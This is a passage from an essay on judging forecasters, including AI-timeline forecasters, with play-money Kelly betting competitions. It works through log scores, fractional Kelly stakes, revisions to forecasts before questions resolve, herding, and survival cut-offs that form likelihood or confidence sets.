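The price can move even if the entrants don't change their forecasts. If they give the same two forecasts on the next question, the price will be 50% if the previous answer was "yes" and 33% if it was "no", because the entrant with the better forecast now has more money.

Wealth shares can be read as probabilities only if one of the entrants is right. Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge that this is often too strong an assumption. Suppose events like the one in the example happen 40% of the time, so that both entrants are wrong by 20 points and the opening price is exactly right. After 200 such questions, 80 of them resolving "yes", the 60% entrant holds 99% of the money and the price is close to 60%. Errors count slightly more against the 20% entrant under the logarithm, and the difference compounds over 200 questions. Anyone who read the final share as a probability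 would be 99% sure of a false model. It is safer to read it as showing that the 60% entrant fitted the answers better than its rival did.

### Many questions and the log score

After several questions, an entrant's wealth is its starting wealth multiplied by *p*/*m* for each event that happened and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*) for each event that didn't. The next table follows two entrants, A and B, through three questions.

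| Question | A's probability | B's probability | Market price | Answer | A's share afterwards | B's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 40% | Yes | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 65% | No | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 23% | Yes | 84% | 16% |

A gave the three answers 60%, 30% and 30%, which multiply to 5.4%. B gave them 20%, 50% and 10%, which multiply to 1%. A's final wealth is 5.4 times B's, because the market prices cancel, as they did for the near-copies in the previous section. When two entrants start with equal money, the ratio of their wealth is the likelihood ratio, and the order of the questions doesn't affect it.

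Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. A's total log score is ln 0.054 = −2.92 and B's is ln 0.01 = −4.61. The difference of 1.69 is the logarithm of 5.4. If entrants start with equal wealth, ranking them by total log score gives the same order as ranking them by final wealth. If their starting amounts differ, the organiser can get that order by adding the logarithm of each entrant's starting share to its score.

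Multiplying an entrant's probabilities gives the right likelihood only if each probability takes account of the answers already known. Suppose two questions always resolve the same way because they describe one event in different words. If one entrant gives "yes" 60% on each question and another gives it 20%, those are also their probabilities for "yes" on both, so the likelihood ratio after two "yes" answers should be 3. If the organiser settles both questions at the original probabilities, the ratio is 9. The organiser should drop one of the questions, or ask for new forecasts on the second after the first has resolved.

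### What betting adds to a log score

Since the ranking is the same, an organiser could skip the betting and publish a column of log scores. Betting mainly makes a loss easier to interpret. Few people can interpret a score of −4.61, but readers can understand that B started with 50 units and has 16 left because A took the rest. MacKay shows that when a Kelly bettor faces a bookmaker, the difference between their log scores equals the logarithm of the factor by which the bettor's bank has grown. An infinitely bad log score, which some people see as a defect of the measure, corresponds to bankruptcy.

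Betting also produces a running market price, which combines the forecasts and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. As Beuoy notes, the final wealth from one set of questions can serve as the starting wealth for another. When forecasts change while a question is still open, wealth depends on the earlier bets as well as the final probabilities. But with one forecast per question, wealth can be calculated from the log scores and the starting amounts alone.

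Using wealth to score forecasts commits the organiser to the log score over other scoring rules. MacKay compares two forecasts of a football match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins. One person gave a win, a draw and a loss 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gave them 55%, 45% and 0%. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors, favours the first because the second put so much on a draw. The log score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, so in a Kelly competition the second person would finish with 10% more money than the first. That seems right for a contest about what happened, though it means that a forecaster who gives an outcome 0% loses no money for doing so unless that outcome happens.

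Profits from other kinds of betting are a poorer guide. In *Economic Darwinism*, Johnstone (2007) simulated gamblers who queue to bet against a bookmaker. Gamblers made more money in future by following the forecaster with the best probability score than by following the one with the highest past profits. Profits in that market depended on more than the forecasts. The play-money competition avoids this problem because every entrant bets at the same price by the same rule.

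### How far the price can fall behind the best entrant

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the market price, used as a forecast, never does much worse than the best entrant, even though nobody knows in advance which entrant that will be. They measure this by log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so a smaller number is better.

Write *L* for the total log loss of the market price and *L*\* for that of the best entrant. The best entrant's wealth has grown by the probability it gave to all the answers, divided by the probability the price gave to them. That factor is e^(*L* − *L*\*), so

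final share = starting share × e^(*L* − *L*\*).

No entrant can hold more than all the money, so the final share is at most 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*L* − *L*\* ≤ ln(1/starting share).

For 20 entrants with equal wealth, the limit is ln 20, or about 3.0, however many questions there are. The best entrant's probability for the full set of answers is therefore at most 20 times the price's. Over 100 questions, the price's probability for the actual outcome is at least 97% of the best entrant's, on a geometric average. Over ten questions, the minimum is only 74%. In the three-question example above, the price had a log loss of 3.44 against A's 2.92. The gap of 0.52 is within the limit of ln 2, or 0.69, for two equal entrants.

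The proof makes no assumption about where the answers come from, so the bound would hold even if an enemy of the organiser chose them. However, the bound only compares the price with the best entrant. If all 20 entrants give 1% to something that then happens, the price will also have been 1%, and the bound will still hold.

### A simulated market

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors, each starting with 1% of the money. They bet repeatedly on the same kind of event, which had a true probability of 50%. The computer drew each bettor's belief at random from between 0 and 1, and the beliefs never changed. The event happened in ten of the first 15 rounds.

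The researchers plotted each bettor's wealth against their belief. The points fell almost perfectly on a Beta distribution, which describes what someone should believe about an unknown frequency after seeing a number of trials, if they started out thinking every frequency was equally likely. The fit follows from the multiplication rule. A bettor with belief *x* gives the 15 results a probability of *x*¹⁰(1 − *x*)⁵, and the Beta curve for ten successes and five failures has the same shape. If the beliefs are evenly spread, the curve implies the following fortunes.

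| Bettor's belief | Wealth after 15 rounds, starting from 1 unit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.002 |
| 50% (the true probability) | 1.5 |
| 67% (the observed frequency) | 3.4 |
| 90% | 0.17 |

The 50% bettor, who was right about the event's probability, has less than half as much money as the 67% bettor, whose forecast matched the lucky run. This follows from the evidence, since the 15 results fit 67% better than 50%. A longer run corrects the mistake. If the event happened in 75 of 150 rounds, the 50% bettor would have nearly 7,000 times as much money as the 67% bettor. But it will be hard to find 150 questions about AI timelines that are as independent as coin tosses. Large errors show up much sooner than moderate ones, and in both runs the 20% bettor has lost nearly everything after 15 rounds.

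### Betting less than the full Kelly stake

Gamblers often stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, in case they have overestimated their advantage. This is called fractional Kelly betting. With λ for the fraction, the stake is λ(*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*). Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is exactly the full Kelly stake of someone whose belief is

*p′* = λ*p* + (1 − λ)*m*.

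Betting less than full Kelly is the same as moving one's belief towards the price. At half Kelly, with the price at 40%, the 60% entrant bets like someone who believes 50%, and the 20% entrant like someone who believes 30%. The price stays at 40% because both have moved towards it by the same proportion. But after a "yes" their shares of the wealth are 62.5% and 37.5%, instead of the 75% and 25% they would be under full Kelly.

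Smaller stakes make elimination much slower. In the next table, the same two entrants keep their forecasts, start with equal wealth, and face a run of questions that all resolve "yes".

| Fraction of the Kelly stake | Questions before the 20% entrant has less than 1% of the money |
|---|---|
| Full | 5 |
| One half | 11 |
| One fifth | 30 |

*Soft-Bayes* (Orseau, Lattimore and Legg, 2019) reaches the same updating formula from machine learning and describes it as "slowing down Bayes". With this formula, an entrant can't lose more than a fraction λ of its wealth on one question, even if it gave 0% to something that happens. Half Kelly would therefore protect entrants from bankruptcy without the floor on probabilities from the previous section. But slower learning weakens the guarantee for the price. The paper's limit on how far the price can fall behind the best entrant is ln(1/starting share)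 divided by λ. For 20 equal entrants, the limit rises from 3 at full Kelly to 6 at half Kelly and 15 at one-fifth Kelly.

It often makes sense for people betting their own money to move their forecasts towards the market price. The forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* suggests half Kelly for people who think they know as much as the market but know different things, and a third Kelly for those whose private information is half as important as the market's. In one online sports contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues cite, the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants, most of whom would have done better by giving that average some weight.

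In a competition meant to display disagreement, the same deference hides some of it. An organiser who asks for private views and then bets them at half Kelly mixes the other entrants' opinions back in. Entrants may also move their own forecasts towards the price, since a forecast equal to the price can't lose money. MacKay did something similar when leading a football forecasting tournament with a few games to go, switching to cautious probabilities that turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers'. The runner-up had been copying the bookmakers all along, so MacKay's lead was fairly safe. Collecting all the forecasts in advance prevents such tactics.

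The case for small stakes is better if the organiser cares most about the price. Kets and colleagues simulated two bettors who believed 30% and 80% when the true probability was 60%. At full Kelly, only the 80% bettor survived in the long run, and the price settled at 80%. When both staked a hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survived and the price averaged 60%, because the less accurate bettor's stakes kept it from settling at 80%. This result doesn't hold in every market. Bottazzi and Giachini (2019), in *Far from the madding crowd*, find that prices among fractional Kelly bettors generally don't converge to the true probabilities, even on average. But they also find that when more than one bettor survives, the average price is closer to the truth, measured by lost information, than any single bettor's belief.

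When entrants bet less than the full Kelly stake, their wealth no longer measures how well each forecast fitted the answers. If the 60% and 20% entrants start with equal wealth and the answers are one "yes" and one "no", the first entrant ends with 60% of the money at full Kelly, whichever answer comes first. At half Kelly, it ends with 54.0% if the "yes" comes first and 54.9% if the "yes" comes last, because recent answers count for more. When Beygelzimer and colleagues ran their 100 bettors at a fifth of the Kelly stake, the price behaved as if each result lost 4% of its weight every round, so a result counted for half as much after 17 rounds. An organiser who wants to report which forecasts the evidence has counted against should therefore use the full Kelly stake, and use the floor to handle overconfident forecasts of zero.

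## Forecasts that are revised before the question resolves

A question such as "Will transformative AI arrive by the end of 2030?" stays open for years, and most forecasters will change their probability several times before it resolves. Scoring only the first forecast ignores what people learn later, while scoring only the last rewards them for waiting until the answer is obvious. Beuoy designed a betting method for forecasts that change during a match or a campaign. Entrants bet again whenever someone revises a forecast, and the organiser values their open bets before the outcome is known.

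### Betting again while earlier bets are open

A and B, the pair from the previous section, start with 50 units each and bet on whether transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2030. A gives it a 60% chance and B gives it 20%. After the opening bets, A holds 41.7 "yes" contracts. A will have 75 units if the event happens and 33.3 if it doesn't, while B will have 25 if it happens and 66.7 if it doesn't.

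Now B revises to 40%. Both entrants' stakes now have to allow for the bets they already hold. Write *b* for what an entrant would have if the event failed to happen, and *c* for how much more it would have if the event happened (a negative number for B). The new Kelly stake, as a fraction of *b*, is

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *m*/(1 − *m*) × (1 + *c*/*b*).

With no open bets, *c* is zero and this becomes the earlier formula, (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*). A negative *f* means selling "yes" contracts. If all the money in the competition adds up to 1, purchases match sales at a price of

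*m* = (*p*₁*b*₁ + *p*₂*b*₂ + …)/(1 − *p*₁*c*₁ − *p*₂*c*₂ − …).

In the example, the price is 0.467/0.917, or 50.9%. B buys 21.8 "yes" contracts from A for 11.1 units, which cancels about half of the original bet.

Marking to market means valuing open bets at the current price, so an entrant's wealth is *b* + *mc*. A now has 33.3 + 0.509 × 41.7 = 54.5 units and B has 45.5. The price is again the average of the two probabilities weighted by wealth, provided wealth includes the current value of open bets. That value depends on the price, so the organiser has to solve for both at once. With several bins, this becomes a matrix calculation that Beuoy compares to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages. Until the question resolves, each entrant's wealth is the average of what all the entrants think its bets are worth, weighted by those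 entrants' wealth.

### When forecasts converge

If B moves to 60%, the two forecasts agree and there is no reason to keep betting. The open bets close at the new price of 60%, leaving A with 33.3 + 0.6 × 41.7 = 58.3 units. The table compares this with other ways the bet could go.

| After the opening bets | A's wealth | B's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| B moves to 60% | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| A moves to 20% | 41.7 | 58.3 |
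| Both move to 40% | 50 | 50 |
| Neither moves, and the event happens | 75 | 25 |
| Neither moves, and the event doesn't happen | 33.3 | 66.7 |

If B moves to 60% and 2030 then ends without transformative AI, A keeps the gain even though B's original forecast was closer to what happened. B would have finished with 66.7 units had it not revised.

This is reasonable if 60% was a good estimate when B adopted it. If the true chance was 60%, A would average 58.3 units by holding the bets until the question resolved, so closing early gives A the same average amount without the risk. If the true chance was still 20%, A would have averaged only 41.7 units by holding, so A gains an average of 16.7 units from B's mistake.

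Beuoy's example is a basketball game that the home team wins. Bob and Alice start with 50 units each and give new probabilities of a home win before each quarter.

| Quarter | Bob | Alice | Market price | Bob's wealth | Alice's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 65% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 45 | 55 |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 66% | 45 | 55 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 41 | 59 |

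Alice and Bob each said 80% twice and 50% twice, so they have the same average Brier score and the same average log score. Alice finishes with 59% of the money because Bob moved to her forecast both times they disagreed. Bob was the first to say 80%, but he went back to 50% before Alice moved to 80%, so he earned nothing for it. Since the two agree by the fourth quarter, Alice would have 59 units even if the home team had lost.

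### Does the method find the better forecast?

Beuoy tested this on a simulated game, similar to volleyball, in which a team had to reach at least 100 points and lead by at least two to win. One model used each team's true chance of winning a point, and the other was wrong in some way. Both updated their forecasts of the winner after every point. The table gives the share of 10,000 games in which each measure ranked the correct model higher.

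| Correct model and its rival | Kelly wealth | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance 50%, rival says 53% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| True chance 53%, rival says 50% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| True chance 50%, rival overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| True chance 50%, rival drifts at random | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

In the first two rows, the average scores show little beyond who won, because the model that leaned towards the winner nearly always scores better. A team that wins 53% of the points wins about 80% of these games. Betting does much better in the last two rows, where the rival keeps changing its forecast for no good reason and loses a little each time it changes back.

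Betting also improves with repetition. Beuoy paired models with point probabilities from 45% to 55%, making 110 combinations, and carried each model's wealth from one game to the next. After one game, betting was the most accurate measure in 50 combinations and lost to an average score in 46. After five games, it won 98 and lost 11. After 50 games, it won 61, lost two and tied the rest.

These simulations favour the method, because one model is always exactly right and neither responds to the other. Even so, the money moves slowly within a game. After 100 points, the correct model in the first row held 52.1% of the money on average, compared with about 54% if the two models had bet on each point separately. In a timelines competition, short questions that resolve should likewise provide more evidence about the forecasters than revisions to a long question.

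One of Beuoy's real examples is a 2022 baseball division race, for which FiveThirtyEight and FanGraphs published weekly forecasts. FiveThirtyEight had the better average log and Brier scores, but FanGraphs finished with 54% of the money. By August, FanGraphs had gained money because it anticipated a rise in the New York Mets' chances and a fall in Philadelphia's, though Atlanta went on to win the division.

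*Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated three models of the 2024 US elections (FiveThirtyEight, The Economist and Silver Bulletin) by calculating how much money a trader who believed each one would have made on the prediction market Polymarket. In Sethi and colleagues' 2024 version of the test, the trader adjusts its holdings whenever the forecast or the price changes. The researchers object to averaging daily Brier scores because the average can reward a flaw in a model. A forecast that drifts towards the eventual winner scores well even if the drift will predictably reverse.

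*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) describes a drift of this kind in Silver Bulletin's forecast. The model discounted Kamala Harris's polling averages after the Democratic convention to adjust for an expected temporary boost. The boost never came, and Donald Trump's probability rose for two weeks and then fell back. No market price or competing model showed the same pattern. Because Trump won, the higher probabilities in those weeks improve the model's average daily score. But a trader who bought Trump contracts on the way up and sold them at the same price on the way down would have made nothing.

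None of the three models beat Polymarket on the presidency, though some clearly beat it in less visible races. Crane and Strumpf found much the same on another exchange, Kalshi, with a simpler trader who bought one contract a day. A trader who believed FiveThirtyEight lost 92 cents per dollar on the presidency and made 58 cents per dollar on House districts, where little money was at stake. But a trader who believed The Economist lost the full dollar on the presidency, which means they bought Harris every day and their return depended on a single election result. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on The Economist's model, makes a similar objection to the Polymarket comparison in a 2025 post also called *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*. He argues that a series of daily forecasts, however long, is a sample of one election.

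### Moving on evidence and moving on each other

Before a question resolves, Beuoy's method rewards entrants whose forecasts the others later move towards. An early entrant deserves that credit if the others move because they have seen new evidence, since the early entrant probably understood something sooner. But if they move because they admire the early entrant, the method rewards influence. Tamay Besiroglu's scheme for ending real-money bets early had the same weakness.

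Forecasters read each other as well as the news, so it is hard to tell whether a revision responds to another forecast or to new evidence. Gelman notes that public forecasts probably influence market prices, and that a new poll moves both. A surprising Iowa poll did this a few days before the 2024 election. Two AI forecasters who move to the same date in the same week may have copied each other or read the same benchmark result.

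Herding also affects entrants who don't take part in it. Near-copies can't change the ratio between two other entrants' wealth while all forecasts stay fixed, but they can when they revise their forecasts. Suppose ten entrants have 10 units each, and A says 60% while B and eight others say 20%. The eight then follow A to 60%. A now has 16.4 units and B has 9.3, although neither has changed its forecast and the question hasn't resolved. If the event then doesn't happen, B finishes with 17.0 units and A with 15.0, whereas B would have finished with twice as much as A if the eight had stayed at 20%.

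Some of the credit for revising early also comes simply from publishing first. If A and B both start at 40% and the same news takes both to 60%, neither should gain. But if A publishes first and they bet before B publishes its revision, A ends with 52 units to B's 48. An organiser can prevent this by collecting everyone's revisions on the same dates and reopening the betting only afterwards.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

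The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, has published enough revisions to show how this would work on real forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists past medians for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the medians about a year and a half earlier.

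| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Suppose Kokotajlo, Lifland and a sceptic had bet on whether such an AI would arrive by the end of 2030, with the sceptic's probability staying at 20% throughout. Kokotajlo's January 2026 median implies a probability of about 50%. The other probabilities in the next table are illustrative guesses that fit the published forecasts. The last column reflects the much earlier dates the team adopted after METR's November report.

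| | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | After METR's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's probability | 65% | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| Lifland's probability | 48% | 35% | 40% | 70% |
| Market price | 44% | 34% | 39% | 61% |
| Kokotajlo's wealth | 33.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 37.6 |
| Lifland's wealth | 33.3 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.1 |
| Sceptic's wealth | 33.3 | 36.7 | 35.5 | 29.3 |

The sceptic falls from first place to last without revising their forecast. Lifland's wealth hardly changes because his probability stays close to the price, so he bets little. All the gains and losses come from two members of one team revising their forecasts. More sceptics would have kept the price lower and changed the size of every gain and loss, so the organiser's choice of entrants matters more here than it does for bets held until the question resolves.

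The team's stated reasons for revising mix evidence with other people's opinions. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he said the main reason was an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing, though he suspected a slowdown in pretraining had shaped his intuitions. Being convinced by a colleague's argument is a good reason to move, and it seems fair to pay the colleague for it. The April 2026 revision rested more on measurements. New models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

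Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated how fast AI's boost to programmers was growing. Surveys of Anthropic staff suggested that the boost was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had a subjective sense that the growth was slower. If Lifland were an entrant, Lifland would earn money when Kokotajlo's deference moved his probability towards Lifland's.

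The same update changed the question. The team had not been clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members had explicitly assumed that nothing would slow it. The team decided that all its forecasts from then on would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2030 on that assumption, but also sees a one-in-four chance of a slowdown that would push the date past 2030. The forecaster's overall probability of arrival by 2030 is then 45%. Switching from the overall forecast to the conditional one would look like a rise of 15 points, and the competition would pay out on it as if there had been news. The organiser should keep the original bets on the original question and open a separate question whose bets become void if a slowdown occurs.

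The simplest remedy for the effects of herding is to keep a second set of accounts in which every entrant's first forecast stays fixed until the question resolves. If B revises its forecast to match A's 60% and transformative AI doesn't arrive by the end of 2030, A will lead by 58.3 to 41.7 in the accounts that use revised forecasts, but B will lead by 66.7 to 33.3 in the fixed ones.

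## Deciding who has survived, and what the surviving set guarantees

An entrant that never gives 0% to what happens cannot go bankrupt. Each answer multiplies its wealth by *p*/*m* or (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*), and because that factor is always positive, its wealth never reaches zero. After a disastrous run it may still have a millionth of a unit left. The organiser therefore needs a wealth cut-off for survival, and should publish it before the first question resolves, because a later cut-off could be chosen to spare or remove a particular entrant.

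### Starting wealth or the leader's wealth

To decide whether an entrant has survived, the organiser can compare its current wealth with its starting wealth or with the richest entrant's current wealth. Under a starting-wealth rule with a cut-off of 1/20, an entrant that began with 50 units drops out at 2.5. Under a leader rule with the same cut-off, it drops out when it has 1/20 of the leader's wealth. The table shows the wealth of the 60% and 20% entrants from the earlier examples over a run of "yes" answers, with equal starting wealth.

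| "Yes" answers so far | 20% entrant's wealth, compared with its start | 20% entrant's wealth, compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 1.2% |

The leader rule drops the 20% entrant after three answers, and the starting-wealth rule drops it after four. When everyone starts with the same amount, the leader rule is always at least as strict as the starting-wealth rule, because the richest entrant never has less than it started with.

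The two rules can differ much more than this. Suppose there are ten entrants, and one gave the full set of answers 20 times the probability each of the others did. That entrant now has 6.9 times its starting wealth, and the other nine have 34% of theirs. The leader rule drops all nine, while the starting-wealth rule keeps them all. If instead nine near-copies share the successful forecast and only one entrant disagrees, the dissenter has 5.5% of its starting wealth and barely survives under the starting-wealth rule, although its forecast is as far behind the leading forecast as before. The starting-wealth rule in effect compares each entrant with the market price, which depends on who else entered, whereas the leader rule compares it with the best entrant, so near-copies make no difference.

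The leader rule produces a likelihood set, which statisticians have used for decades. When entrants start with equal wealth, the ratio of two entrants' wealth is their likelihood ratio, so the rule keeps every forecast whose likelihood is at least a chosen fraction of the highest. R. A. Fisher suggested cut-offs of 1/2, 1/5 and 1/15 in 1956, and A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall later took up the idea of drawing conclusions from this ratio. Shafer (2024), in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, names Fisher's bands: "very good" down to 1/2, "good" down to 1/5, "satisfactory" down to 1/15, and "unsatisfactory" below that. On this scale, the 20% entrant is good after one "yes", satisfactory after two and unsatisfactory after three.

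In one of Shafer's examples, an event happens in 70 of 100 trials, and each competing forecast assigns it one fixed probability throughout. The likelihood set of good or very good forecasts runs from 61% to 78%, which is almost identical to the ordinary 95% confidence interval of 61% to 79%.

### When the surviving set is a confidence set

Shafer proposes nearly the same competition as the one described here and writes that the resulting set "is not a confidence set." It contains the forecasts that predicted these data relatively well, but inclusion is no indication that a forecast is true or will predict other data well.

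The starting-wealth rule produces a confidence set if one of the entrants is correct. This is a strong condition, because every probability that entrant gives must be the true chance of the event, given everything that has happened so far.

To see why, let *R* be a correct entrant's starting wealth divided by its current wealth. *R* starts at 1 and reaches 20 when the entrant has a twentieth of its starting wealth left.

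1. A "yes" multiplies the entrant's wealth by *p*/*m*, so it multiplies *R* by *m*/*p*. A "no" multiplies *R* by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *p*).
2. Because the entrant is correct, "yes" really does have probability *p*. The average multiplier is therefore *p* × *m*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *m*)/(1 − *p*) = *m* + (1 − *m*) = 1. Whatever the price, *R* stays the same on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.
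3. Suppose the organiser stops the competition as soon as *R* reaches 1/*a*, or after some fixed number of questions if it never does. No stopping plan can change the average result of a fair game, so *R* still averages 1 at the end.
4. Let *q* be the probability that *R* reached 1/*a*. In those cases *R* is at least 1/*a*, and in all other cases it is at least zero. Its average is therefore at least *q*/*a*. Since the average is 1, *q* can be at most *a*.

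For example, if *p* is 60% and the price is 40%, *R* has a 60% chance of falling by a third and a 40% chance of rising by half, so its average stays the same. The argument works for any number of questions, so a correct entrant has at most a 5% chance of *ever* falling to a twentieth of its starting wealth. If one entrant is correct, the surviving set therefore contains it in at least 95% of repeated competitions, as a 95% confidence set must.

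The limit in step 4 is Ville's inequality, published in 1939. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) traces confidence sets built from running likelihood ratios to Robbins in 1970. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the inequality is usually "quite tight" in practice. It is looser in a small competition because a correct entrant can win only so much. If two entrants start with equal money, the correct one can at most double its share, so *R* never falls below 1/2. Replacing zero with 1/2 in step 4 lowers the limit from 5% to 2.6%. With ten equal entrants, the limit is 4.5%.

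Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove a version that covers unequal starting wealth. They use Bayesian probabilities where the competition uses wealth shares, but the arithmetic is the same. In one example, an urn holds 1,000 balls, 650 green and 350 red. Each possible number of green balls gets a starting weight, like an entrant's stake, and each draw shifts weight towards the numbers under which that colour was more likely. After 61 draws, the 95% set contained only numbers that made green the majority. The starting weights can be anything, provided nobody chooses them after seeing the data. A good guess makes the set smaller, but the set is valid even if the guess is terrible. An organiser can therefore give more money to entrants with good track records and keep the guarantee.

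### Looking early and eliminating for good

An ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If the organiser recalculates it after every answer and stops when the result looks interesting, the interval will miss the truth more often than its stated error rate. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of an error over the whole competition, so the organiser can check the wealth after every answer and stop at any time.

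Eliminations can also be permanent. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) includes a short proof that a set built this way keeps its guarantee even if eliminated members can never return. An eliminated entrant should still keep betting in the background, because removing its money would change the prices the other entrants face.

If elimination is permanent, every entrant can be eliminated. Suppose the 60% and 20% entrants compete, and four "yes" answers are followed by twelve "no" answers. The 20% entrant drops out during the "yes" answers and the 60% entrant during the "no" answers. If one of them were correct, the chance of both being eliminated would have been at most 5%, so an empty surviving set is evidence that neither is correct. A competition that lets entrants return can't provide this evidence, because some entrant always has at least their starting wealth.

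The choice of 1/20 is a convention. *R* is a betting score, Shafer's (2021) term in *Testing by betting* for the factor by which someone has multiplied their money by betting against a forecast. Here the bettor is imaginary and believes the market price. Shafer suggests that a score of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. A cut-off of 1/20 is stricter than the 5% significance test. That test uses a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. Under a conversion that Shafer admits is arbitrary, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a betting score of only 3.5, and a score of 20 to a p-value of about 0.002.

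Shafer also proposes replacing "95% confidence" with a "20-warranty". For a surviving set, this would mean that either the set contains the correct forecast or the imaginary bettor has multiplied their money by 20 by betting against that forecast. The wording reminds readers that unlikely bets sometimes win.

The guarantee applies only to bets held until their questions resolve. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, and the price drops from 40% to 20% because other entrants revise their forecasts. The bets of an entrant that stays at 60% fall in value from 100 units to 83 before the question resolves. Valuing bets at current prices (marking to market) can therefore push a correct entrant below the cut-off more often than the limit allows. A confidence claim should rest on the accounts that keep first forecasts fixed, and on questions that are unrelated or asked one after another.

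### Why the leader rule guarantees less

If *n* entrants start with equal wealth, the leader can have at most *n* times its starting wealth, since that is all the money. An entrant with a fraction *a* of the leader's wealth therefore has at most *n* × *a* times its starting wealth. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a correct entrant ever falls that low is at most *n* × *a*. For ten entrants and a cut-off of 1/20, this limit is 50%, so the leader rule guarantees only 50% confidence, compared with 95% for the same cut-off under the starting-wealth rule.

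Counting the nine rivals separately improves the figure slightly. Each has at most a 5% chance of ever getting 20 times as much money as the correct entrant, so the chance that any of them does is at most 45%. This bound can't be lowered without knowing more about the forecasts, as an extreme example shows. A question has 20 equally likely bins, the correct entrant gives each bin 5%, and each of the nine rivals puts 100% on a different bin. The outcome has a 45% chance of landing in one of those nine bins. If it does, the rival that chose that bin ends up with 20 times as much money as the correct entrant, and the leader rule drops the correct entrant. The starting-wealth rule keeps the correct entrant because it still has 48% of its original money.

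The leader rule picks out the luckiest rival in hindsight. Shafer's rule against such selection requires someone who makes several bets against one forecaster to report the total winnings divided by the total stakes, not just the bet that paid off. The market price satisfies this rule automatically because it averages every rival's forecast.

Real forecasts overlap far more than those in the example, so the risk would usually be well below 45%. But an organiser who wants to guarantee 95% confidence with ten entrants and a leader rule needs a cut-off of 1/180, since nine rivals at 1/180 each add up to 5%. A likelihood set with a cut-off of 1/20 still fairly describes which forecasts are close to the best, as long as nobody calls it a 95% confidence set.

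### When no entrant is correct

In the urn example, every possible number of green balls has a stake, so one of them must be right. A competition on AI timelines has perhaps ten or twenty entrants out of an unlimited number of possible forecasts, and nobody claims to know the exact chance of every event. If no entrant is correct, the surviving set cannot contain a correct forecast at any cut-off, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

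In the earlier example of 200 questions, where events happened 40% of the time, both rules would have dropped the 20% entrant and kept the 60% entrant. The survivor is not a 95% confidence set, because its forecast was wrong by 20 percentage points throughout.

A small forecasting error weakens the guarantee less. Suppose the true chance is always 58%, an entrant always says 60%, and the price stays at 40%. *R* then grows by 1.7% per question on average, and over 50 questions the limit on the chance of elimination rises from 5% to 11%. The guarantee weakens gradually as the best entrant's errors grow and the number of questions increases, but the organiser can't work out by how much without knowing the true chances.

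So a betting competition can produce a confidence set, but Shafer's warning is right for any competition on AI that someone is likely to run. In every case, each survivor gave the actual answers more than a twentieth of the probability that the market price gave them, but this describes only its past forecasts.

### Why the set is not a range of dates

Even when one entrant is correct, the 95% guarantee is about whether the correct forecast survives, not whether the milestone arrives within the survivors' range of median dates. Suppose those medians run from 2029 to 2034, and the correct forecast is among the survivors. It gives the milestone a 25% chance of arriving before 2029, a 40% chance from 2029 to 2034 and a 35% chance later. The milestone then has a 60% chance of arriving outside the range of medians, even though the correct forecast survived.

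The organiser could turn the surviving set into a range of dates by taking every survivor's current 90% interval and reporting everything from the earliest start to the latest end. If one entrant is correct, the range can miss the date only if that entrant has dropped out, which has at most a 5% chance, or if the date falls outside that entrant's interval, which has a 10% chance. The range would therefore contain the date at least 85% of the time. But it would be extremely wide, since Kokotajlo's earlier 80% interval alone ran past 2050.

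The 85%, like the 95%, describes how often the procedure works over many competitions. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas warn readers not to interpret their sets as credible intervals, even though they use Bayesian formulas to calculate them.

### Keeping everyone not shown to be worse than the best

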